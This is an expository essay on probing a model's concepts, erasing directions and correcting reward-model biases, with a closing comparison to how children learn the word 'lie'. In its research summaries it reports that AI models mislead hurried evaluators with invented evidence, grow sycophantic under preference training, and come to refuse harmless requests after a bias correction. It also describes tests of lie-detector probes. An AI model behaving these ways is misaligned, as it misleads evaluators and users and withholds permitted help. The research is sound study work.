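Suppose a model has only two axes, one for kindness and one for length. The kind examples happen to be longer, so they average (1, 0.6) and the unkind ones average (−1, −0.6). The difference of means is (2, 1.2), and dividing it by its norm, 2.33, gives the direction (0.86, 0.51). If the researcher balances length across the two groups, the direction is (1, 0) instead. The cutoff is zero in both cases.

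| Text | Position | Score with longer kind examples | Score with length balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| average kind example | (1, 0.6) | 1.17 | 1 |
| neutral and long | (0, 1) | 0.51 | 0 |
| kind and short | (1, −1) | 0.34 | 1 |
| unkind and very long | (−1, 2) | 0.17 | −1 |

The unbalanced probe scores a long neutral text almost half as high as a typical kind text, and it classifies a very long unkind text as kind. The model represents kindness and length separately, so the error comes entirely from the examples used to train the probe.

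In a second model, length does leak into the kindness axis, so the neutral long text is at (0.3, 1). The unbalanced probe scores it 0.77. A researcher who had only that probe would see a response to length in both models and couldn't tell which one had the leak. The balanced difference of means correctly gives 0 for the first model and 0.3 for the second.

Logistic regression can miss the leak. If length varies within both balanced groups, the best direction for the second model is proportional to (1, −0.3), which subtracts the leak and gives the neutral long text a score of zero. This probe shows that kindness can be read from the activations without length, but not that the model reads it that way.

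### Accurate probes that never saw the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can perform using correlates alone. They used ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected pictures without horses that this probe had misclassified as containing them, and used those as the positive examples to train a second probe.

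The second probe's training pictures contained no horses. Yet on real test pictures, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes, which the paper calls concept activation vectors, had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For sink and toilet, the figure was 0.44.

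Part of the similarity comes from the method, because the first probe was used to select the second one's examples. Some of the misclassified pictures may also have shown animals, such as cows, that share real features with horses. But the 74% still shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that a probe has found its concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three better measures:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy after replacing the background with a random picture that doesn't contain the object.
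- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence that comes from the part of the picture where the object is.
- Augmentation robustness is how little the score changes when someone flips the picture, removes its colour, adds noise or swaps the background.

| Probe | Normal accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 80% | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% |
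| Logistic regression, ignoring position in the picture | 85% | 57% |
| Trained on outlines of the object | 63% | 59% |
| Trained on outlines, ignoring position | 73% | 61% |

Training the probe on outlines helped, and so did making it give a feature the same weight wherever it appeared. More training pictures improved the accuracy of logistic regression but not of the difference of means. The best accuracy on the hard pictures is only 61%, though a pasted background may cause errors in the network as well as in the probe.

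All of this evidence comes from a vision model, and some of the remedies don't transfer to language. For example, nobody can outline the kindness in a paragraph the way they can outline an object in an image. Hard accuracy does have an equivalent in language, which is to test a probe on passages that keep the kind act but change the manners.

### Control tasks

An older worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

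On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The difference was a good argument for simple probes, though later papers disputed the details. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether success on random labels comes only from the probe.

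Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference is unreliable when the examples are confounded. A "kindness" probe that detects length instead would still have high selectivity, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a newer version that handles this better. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position and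 label but removes any other link between activation and label. In the two models they tested, the real probes beat these controls by averages of 0.28 and 0.26 in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

A researcher could shuffle the kindness labels among equally courteous texts. In the storybooks, every polite character is kind, so shuffling would change nothing and the selectivity would correctly come out as zero. But the researcher could only design this test after thinking of courtesy as a possible correlate.

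### Probes for truth

Researchers have tested probes for truth more thoroughly than probes for any moral concept. One early idea was to do without labels, so that people's mistakes couldn't get into the probe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) answers each question with both "Yes" and "No" and fits a probe to the two sets of activations. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two answers being true, the loss is

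[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, and the second when one of them is close to zero.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this loss doesn't favour truth. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised methods often sorted the prompts by the added word, and their accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods found Alice's opinion.

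In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a wider range of methods, including some that train on easy labelled questions with the aim of generalising to hard ones. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. On comments from news sites, methods picked up toxicity rather than other features. Combining several predictors helped only sometimes. An unsupervised search for kindness would probably find whichever of kindness, courtesy and pleasantness was most prominent.

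Labels help, but they don't remove the problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that its probes were nearly perfect on simple statements from the fourth layer onwards. Between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, so they ranked the false ones above the true ones. This error disappeared in the middle layers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that probes for medical truth mostly still work when the register changes but can fail on negation or a different set of exam questions.

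These probes detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a classifier that uses only the words of a statement. After training on comparisons of numbers, that classifier was right about 49% of the time on Spanish translations, while published truth probes were right 97% of the time. The probes could still be detecting something that merely accompanies truth.

### Reversing the correlation

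von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that possibility by building data in which truth and its usual companions come apart. In one set, the model has to add seven and six and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so the false answer is the obedient one. In another set, earlier examples make false answers more likely than true ones. In a third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false.

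They also had models play people such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and tested whether probes still flagged the false answers. In one version, each answer kept the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In a harder version, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

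| What the probe was trained on | Characters, own prompts | Characters, same prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against the character's belief | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Role-played honesty and lying | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
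| About 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the eight earlier probes did well in the first column, but every one failed at least one of the three tests on the right. The probe with the most training data did almost as badly as possible on obedience. The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising because its extra examples include true answers that break an instruction, but its improvement on the characters is evidence that the earlier probes had been relying on correlates.

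Lists of correlates can be incomplete. On Gemma 4, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but had an AUROC of only 0.17 on the characters with the same prompt. Something else, not yet identified, was misleading it.

A reversed probe can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. On the ally's turns, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those turns could be measuring either one. One model learned to lie to the rival every time. A probe trained on the ally's turns had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on the rival's turns, which researchers could take to mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of turn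 reached 1.000.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole difference. Testing on more of the ally's turns would not have exposed the problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes both scored perfectly on new ally turns, but on the rival's turns one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Truth and goodness

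*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) includes a moral category among its five types of truth. The moral examples describe conduct, such as telling a jury the correct information, and are labelled by whether people generally consider that conduct ethical. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, so a direction fitted to ordinary facts also separated ethical conduct from unethical conduct.

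This could mean that models represent truth and goodness partly together, much as small models mix morality and grammar. Or both sets of examples could share a correlate, such as sounding like something a well-behaved assistant would say. Two other results from the same study make the second explanation hard to dismiss. The probes performed close to chance when a model changed its answer to please the user, and when the prompt asked for a dishonest speaker, which made a true statement the unexpected one. A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them, so a general direction exists, but training on narrow examples doesn't reliably find it.

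### The geometry of moral concepts

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines the angles between moral directions. The study trains six probes on small OLMo models, one for each category of a psychological theory of morality: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It trains each probe on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic.

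The cosines between the six moral directions averaged 0.26. They would be close to 1 if the model had only a general sense that a text involves morality, and close to 0 if the six concepts had nothing in common. The cosines between six non-moral probes built in the same way, for features such as tense and grammaticality, averaged 0.013, so the method doesn't produce the overlap by itself.

However, changing the examples can also make probe directions overlap. When the non-moral probes all used one shared set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, about twice that of the moral probes, because each probe had partly learned to recognise the shared set. Anyone who finds that the directions for kindness and courtesy overlap should first check whether the two probes had the same negative examples.

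The moral overlap of 0.26 has at least two possible explanations. The six concepts may share something moral, or moral sentences may simply be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control set of emotional but non-moral sentences would distinguish between these explanations, but leaves that test for later work.

The study also provides only limited evidence about bundling, because its probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones. The care probe therefore detects whether a sentence involves care or harm, not whether somebody was kind. A probe for kindness needs unkind acts among its negative examples, and a test of whether kindness is bundled with courtesy needs some of those acts to be courteous.

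### A sequence of tests

Together, these results suggest an order for testing whether courtesy is part of a model's concept of kindness.

1. **Balance the examples.** Write equal numbers of kind and courteous, kind and rude, unkind and courteous, and unkind and rude texts, matched for length and topic. Leave out the word "kind" and its synonyms, since a probe could simply read them.
2. **Reverse the correlation.** Test the probe on new texts, preferably by other writers, in which the kind people are rude and the unkind ones polite. An AUROC near 1 means that the probe follows kindness, and one near 0 means that it follows manners.
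3. **Add unrelated attributes.** Build probes for features such as tense in the same way. If the kindness direction overlaps with tense as much as with courtesy, the overlap probably comes from the method.
4. **Intervene.** Change the activations along the courtesy direction and see whether the model's own kindness ratings change. Compare the effect with changes of the same size along random directions.

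The order matters because an intervention along a confounded direction changes two things at once, so nobody can tell which one caused the effect.

The first three steps mainly test the probe. A kindness probe can pass them all while the model's own kindness ratings still depend partly on courtesy, because logistic regression can correct for a leak that the model doesn't. It would help to train a second probe on the same balanced texts, using the model's ratings as labels. If that probe gives weight to courtesy and the one trained on people's labels doesn't, the model has the information it needs to rate kindness properly but isn't using it.

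### Removing a direction

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that a probe can no longer find a concept in them. The simplest form subtracts each activation's component along one direction, as Cho and colleagues did with the moral direction. Iterative nullspace projection does this repeatedly, each time training a new probe on what remains and removing that probe's direction. A later method, LEACE, calculates the smallest change after which no linear probe can predict the concept better than one that ignores the activations.

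Removing one direction often leaves others that predict the same concept. Ying and colleagues found five directions, all at right angles, that each predicted truth well across all their data sets. When they removed these general directions, they could still find others that worked within a single data set, so each type of truth also had its own signal.

Erasure depends on its examples as much as probing does. In the example with kindness and length, removing the unbalanced direction (0.86, 0.51) leaves some information about kindness, even though it brings the averages of the two original groups together at (0, 0). A kind text of medium length moves from (1, 0) to (0.26, −0.44), and an unkind one moves to (−0.26, 0.44), so a probe trained on balanced texts could still separate them. The erasure also makes long texts look unkind, since it moves the neutral long text from (0, 1) to (−0.44,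 0.74).

If removing a direction changes a model's behaviour more than removing random ones does, the model was probably using something along that direction. The comparison with random directions is needed because any disturbance can do some damage. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) suppressed nine units that a probe had linked to false answers in a small Gemma model. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random units from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the chosen units.

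A specific effect still doesn't show that the probe has found the only place where the model stores a concept, or even the main one. Of the 22 units that Cavus and colleagues selected in three experiments, 19 were strongly correlated with unselected units, many of which might have worked equally well.

The absence of an effect is harder to interpret. If removing the courtesy direction leaves the kindness ratings unchanged, the model may not use courtesy to rate kindness. It may also still have the information, because it keeps a second copy, stores it in a form that a linear probe can't find, or computes it again in a later layer.

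A direction can also predict a concept well even if the model doesn't use it. Ying and colleagues steered a small Llama model along its truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, but the general direction slightly reduced it. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect what the model says. A general kindness direction could likewise flag unkind replies well but fail to make a model kinder when used to steer it.

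## Whether correction removes a correlate or shifts reliance to another

Training a reward model to stop favouring courtesy may make it rely more on length, warmth and agreement with the user, which tend to go with courtesy. Developers usually check the correction on pairs where the more courteous reply is the less caring one. A model that picks the caring reply in these pairs may still rely more on those other features than it did before.

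### How the weight can move

Adding length as a second incidental correlate to the earlier example of care and courtesy shows how this happens. Each feature has a variance of 1, and each pair of features has an average product of 0.5. The preferred responses lead by 0.4 on care and by 0.3 each on courtesy and length. The table gives the weights in the same units as before. In the last two rows, ties make up a quarter of the data, and each feature that differs within them has a variance of 3, as in the earlier example.

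| Ties added | Weight on care | Weight on courtesy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| ties that differ only in courtesy | 0.320 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| ties that differ in courtesy and length, independently | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The ties that differ only in courtesy reduce courtesy's weight, but length's weight then rises because length also helps predict the labels. With enough of these ties, courtesy's weight falls to zero and length's rises to 0.133. Ties that differ in both features avoid this shift, which is a reason to prefer varied ties to ones aimed at a single feature.

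Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that training an image classifier to ignore one known shortcut made it rely more on another.

### Test data and the trained model's own replies

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens when developers remove one bias from a reward model and then train a language model using the corrected scores. They use "reward bias substitution" for cases where this shifts the language model towards another incidental feature without improving its replies.

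The audit distribution is the set of prompts and replies on which developers test the reward model, usually a fixed benchmark. The policy-induced distribution is what the language model writes after training. A correction can remove all of the reward model's reliance on length in the audit distribution but have quite different effects in the policy-induced distribution.

The possible outcomes depend on how the trained model's replies compare with those of a model trained on the uncorrected reward:

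| Actual quality of the replies | Other incidental features stay the same | Another incidental feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| rises | success | contaminated success |
| stays the same | no effect | substitution |
| falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the audit data developers used to design the correction. For example, a length correction fitted to human judgments may behave differently from one fitted to a language model's judgments.

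Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit data alone can always tell success, substitution and overcorrection apart, even if the developers know the actual quality of every audit reply. A simplified version of the proof uses the earlier formula for training against a reward. Suppose the reward model gives accuracy a weight of 1, length a weight of 0.5 and confidence no weight, and a correction removes the weight on length. If the features of the starting model's replies follow a joint normal distribution with variances of 1, and β = 1, removing that weight changes the average of any other feature by

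−0.5 × (the feature's correlation with length in the starting model's replies)

Four starting models, with correlations of 0.4, −0.4 or 0, give four outcomes:

| In the starting model, longer replies are | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| less accurate, equally confident | +0.2 | 0 | success |
| less accurate, less confident | +0.2 | +0.2 | contaminated success |
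| more accurate, less confident | −0.2 | +0.2 | harmful substitution |
| more accurate, equally confident | −0.2 | 0 | overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit data are the same in all four rows, so every audit score is the same too.

The proof requires the audit replies to come from a source other than the starting model, as they do in most benchmarks. Developers who sampled replies from the starting model could weight each one by e^(score/β) and estimate the result of training in advance. This would take a huge number of samples if training moved the model far.

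Despite its name, "substitution" also includes cases like this one, where the reward model's reliance doesn't move from one feature to another as it did in the example with ties. The reward model gave no weight to confidence. Confidence rose only because shorter replies happened to be more confident, but the user still gets a more overconfident assistant.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

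To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
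| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The larger penalty made the model more confident and less accurate on open questions, and its confidence became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them and called the correction a success. The model's tendency to give up correct answers when users objected did not change significantly.

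Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to reward confidence as a sign of quality. They did not test whether this reward for confidence caused the change, so the penalty alone could have removed the hedges.

The penalty of 8 also overcorrected the bias towards length, making replies 22 tokens shorter than before training. The penalty of 4 brought length back to about where it started, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. So the experiment is better evidence about the harm from overcorrecting for a correlate than about the harm from neutralising it. Even for the larger penalty, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

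### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring reply out of many.

The first, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores depend on length across all prompts and subtracts that dependence. On one set of prompts, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models that had favoured longer replies now favoured shorter ones. This can happen because some questions need long answers and are also hard to answer well, so the overall correlation mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. Only the latter matter when choosing a reply. The quality of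 the chosen replies fell for two reward models and rose for two.

The second correction removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the chosen replies for four. This suggests that correcting one feature does not always backfire, though an independent test would be useful because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the method.

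They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only in the re-tests. Twelve reported better replies from the trained model but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure or isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's replies. None reported enough to establish success as Lamparth and colleagues define it, but their standard is demanding, and a correction that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed.

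Two of the methods described earlier are in the survey. Crome, one of the twelve, uses causal rubrics. The replies it chose refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those chosen by an ordinary reward model. The reweighting method of Wang, Donoway and Murfet, one of the thirteen, gave less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful reply beat a short refusal. The reward model came to favour short refusals of harmless requests, so its accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 points. That looks like substitution, or like the loss of a feature that mattered.

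### Edits that varied too little

Researchers in text classification encountered a related problem around 2020. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had paid people to make small edits that changed an example's correct label, hoping classifiers would learn which words mattered. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared 8,300 of these examples, originals and edits together, with 8,300 ordinary ones. Classifiers trained on the two sets did about equally well on text from other sources. Those trained on the edited set did worse on a test that added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true". The edited set also had only about 70% as many distinct short phrases, because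 an edited sentence repeats most of the original.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) explained why such edits can do harm. Suppose the first sentence says a woman's two children are eating pizza, and the second says the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence changes the label from entailment to contradiction. The word "two" now appears once with each label, so it looks irrelevant. A classifier trained on many such pairs may ignore numbers and so miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

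In Joshi and He's experiments, classifiers trained on edits that inserted words scored 79% on new edits of the same kind but only 55% on edits involving negation. Classifiers trained on ordinary examples scored 69% on the negation edits. The edits also introduced a new correlate, because people often made a contradiction by adding a word such as "not". When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit without increasing the number of examples, the classifiers performed better on text from other sources.

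Later work tried to make the edits more varied:

- *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) aimed for a broad range of changes in meaning, citing Joshi and He's result.
- Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, gave a language model naturally occurring text to draw on when it edited examples. This improved performance on unfamiliar data more than other augmentation methods did.
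- Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, allowed larger and looser edits, which in some settings worked better than edits written by people.

Preference training should be less vulnerable to the original problem. In a classifier's training data, the word "two" appears with both labels, but a reward model learns from the difference between two replies, so whatever they share cancels out. If two replies differ only in practical help, the pair contains no evidence that listening is irrelevant to kindness. But if all the added pairs are about practical help, the reward model will learn little from them about listening.

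### Sycophancy from pairs that don't display it

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that checking preference pairs for replies that show a bad habit can miss the source of the problem. They studied OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and intermediate versions are public.

The test uses 1,000 factual questions that the models first answer correctly. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a flat claim that the answer is wrong. The models abandoned their correct answers in 12% of cases before preference training and 32% afterwards.

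In about half of the preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the better reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the worse. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the better and worse replies, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The preference pairs themselves look harmless. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs contain more than one exchange, and the user corrects a fact in just 11. None of those 11 shows a model wrongly giving in. The preferred replies agree with the user no more often than the rejected ones. When just one of the two replies endorses a false assumption, that reply is preferred only 10.6% of the time, so if anything the pairs discourage such agreement.

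The likely explanation is that the pairs teach the model to resemble one writer and not the other. If one model writes every winner and another every loser, the score that best explains the labels is

ln(probability that the winning writer produces the reply ÷ probability that the losing writer does)

This score reflects all the differences between the two writers. A model that learns the score from neutral replies may also copy how the winning writer behaves in conversations outside the data.

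Fifteen further training runs with other pairs of writers support this. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. This is strong evidence that the choice of writers matters, but larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a difference in size or ability. A tiny model might also keep its answer because it takes little account of the objection. In that case, the trained model may have learned to respond to users in general, including when they are right. The test did not measure this.

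Blank and colleagues used a probe to find the training pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy, but removing 60,000 of them did not reduce it. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Six other methods that contrast good replies with bad ones had at least as large an effect, while training only on the good replies had less than half the effect.

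They suggest using writers with similar rates of sycophancy, for instance by having a judge pick winners and losers from the replies of many models. The other half of OLMo's pairs were chosen this way from the replies of 23 models, and training on those pairs alone caused less than half of the increase.

Some contrast pairs have this problem too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o rewrote the losing reply in each added pair, so a reward model could learn to avoid GPT-4o's other habits as well as the one the pairs targeted. Ties with random labels should be safer, because each writer wins about half the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether such ties would have prevented the rise in OLMo's sycophancy.

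### The limit set by the judge

Someone also has to decide which replies are equally good. Moya and colleagues assume in their calculations that two tied replies have identical target features, but a judge can assess only how good the replies look.

Suppose that some kinds of false appeal in a reply, such as a confident tone, fool only hasty readers, while others, such as a convincing invented source, fool careful readers too. A hasty reader's score is then the reply's actual goodness plus both kinds of false appeal, and a careful reader's score is its actual goodness plus only the second kind.

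| | Actual goodness | Appeal that fools everyone | Appeal that fools hasty readers | Hasty reader's score | Careful reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slick reply | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The careful reader calls this a tie. A reward model that scores replies like a hasty reader rates the slick one 3 points higher, and training on the tie shrinks that gap. A reward model that had somehow learned actual goodness would rate the plain reply 2 points higher, and training on the same tie would shrink that gap too. Training on ties therefore pulls a reward model towards the judge's standard, whether the model starts out worse or better than the judge.

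Tie training's developers present it as a remedy for models that learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, and treat incorrect labels as a separate problem. They accept that ties can't take a model beyond the most careful judgment available, but argue that even with an imperfect judge, ties reduce the weight given to a hasty impression. They also point out that a judge who has to pick a winner between two nearly equal replies is likely to pick the one with more superficial appeal, and that calling the pair a tie keeps this bias out of the label.

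This is a good defence as long as careful judgments are clearly better than hasty ones, as they often are. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators who were short of time, for instance by making up evidence. They also cite an experiment in which a weak model judged answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Ties chosen by the stronger judges would target these errors.

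Kindness is harder, because even a careful judge sees only the reply, not its effect on the person who received it. Advice that sounds kind may leave someone worse off a month later.

### What a convincing repair would report

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the language model's own replies, either after training or by picking the highest-scoring of many replies. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two or more unrelated starting models, and reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. The spread matters because halving every score leaves the reward model's rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.

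These measurements would distinguish the possible outcomes, but only for someone who can also measure actual quality. For a claim that a model's concept of kindness no longer includes courtesy, a convincing report would need to include:

- ratings of the trained model's replies by people who did not label the training data and who have more time or information than those who did, ideally including what happened to the users
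- changes in features that the correction did not target, chosen in advance, such as length, warmth, confidence, agreement and refusals
- results for several strengths of correction, since a weak one might help where a strong one does harm
- cases where manner does contribute to kindness, such as breaking bad news, to detect overcorrection
- a comparison with the same amount of ordinary training data
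- which models or people wrote the better and worse replies, and how those writers differ in other ways

Even a report like this could rule out substitution only among the features it measured.

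## Whether feedback that repairs children's words would repair a model's values

The experiments in which adults narrowed the meanings children gave to words all used names for objects, such as "candle" and "ball". "Lie" is a better test of the comparison with models, because calling a statement a lie condemns it as well as describing it, and because nobody can point to what makes it a lie. Lying is usually defined as saying something you believe is false in order to deceive someone. A child can often see that a statement is false, but not what the speaker believes or intends.

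| Statement | False | Speaker believes it is false | Speaker means to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl who broke a vase says she didn't | yes | yes | yes |
| A boy says a shop is open, not knowing that it has closed | yes | no | no |
| A man says his suitcase weighs a ton | yes | yes | no |
| A girl says the biscuits are gone to keep them for herself, but her brother has already eaten them | no | yes | yes |

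If adults mostly say "lie" about cases like the vase, a child who takes the word to mean "false statement" will be right nearly every time.

### How children learn "lie"

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Jean Piaget reported that some young children called swear words lies. He thought they did this because adults treat both as wrong things to say. If he was right, their concept of a lie included an incidental correlate, adult disapproval, much as "hot" may have included prohibition for some of Rescorla's toddlers.

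Piaget also found that children of five to seven called honest mistakes lies, even though they knew mistakes were different from deliberate falsehoods. *Children's Use of Gaze, Limb Movement, Vocal Pitch and Valence Cues* (Sullivan, 1992) summarises two later studies of this error. In 1984 Heinz Wimmer, Silvia Gruber and Josef Perner told children stories in which a character unknowingly passed on false information. Of those aged four and a half to six and a half, 70% said the character had lied. But the children based their moral ratings on the speaker's intention, and they praised well-meaning speakers equally whether their statements were true or false.

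In 1983 Candida Peterson, James Peterson and Diane Seeto tested people from age five to adulthood. Most children up to 11 called exaggerations, jokes and even wrong guesses lies, and so did many adults. Some of the children's apparent errors may therefore accurately reflect how the people around them talk, just as a reward model can learn to score courtesy highly because its labellers do.

Strichartz and Burton (1990), in *Lies and Truth*, tested 150 people in five groups, from nursery school children to adults. Their results support the idea that people compare a statement with a typical lie, which is a false statement the speaker disbelieves and makes in order to deceive. The younger children relied mostly on whether the statement was true, and adults mostly on what the speaker believed.

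*Right and righteous* (Lyon, Quas and Carrick, 2013) reports two studies. The first used stories about characters who named an object correctly or incorrectly. Children older than two were better than chance at calling the false statements lies, and they also judged those statements to be bad. In the second study, 128 children aged three to five had to tell lies from mistakes by keeping track of what the speaker knew, and they scored below chance. Guessing would have put them at chance, so they were consistently following the wrong feature, like a truth probe whose AUROC is close to 0.

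Children may also associate lying with unpleasantness. Sullivan showed children videotapes of actors who said they liked or disliked various clothes, films and television programmes. Children in kindergarten and second grade were more inclined to think an actor was lying when the actor expressed dislike. Fourth graders were more suspicious of actors who expressed liking, perhaps because they had learned that people feign pleasure to be polite. In a 1982 study by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, the change came only after tenth grade. The younger children's responses aren't clear evidence of bundling, although they resemble the confusion of kindness with manners. The children had no way of knowing whether the actors were lying, so they may have used unpleasantness as a clue without thinking it was part of what "lie" means.

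### Whether "wrong" begins as "what adults forbid"

Piaget thought a child's whole idea of wrongness starts with adult authority. Adults impose rules whose reasons a small child can't understand, so having a bath before bed seems as much a law of nature as pebbles sinking in water. At this stage, Piaget wrote, "Right is to obey the will of the adult." Children later learn to consider other people's intentions by cooperating with others as equals. On this account, a young child is much like a reward model, which learns only what its raters approve of.

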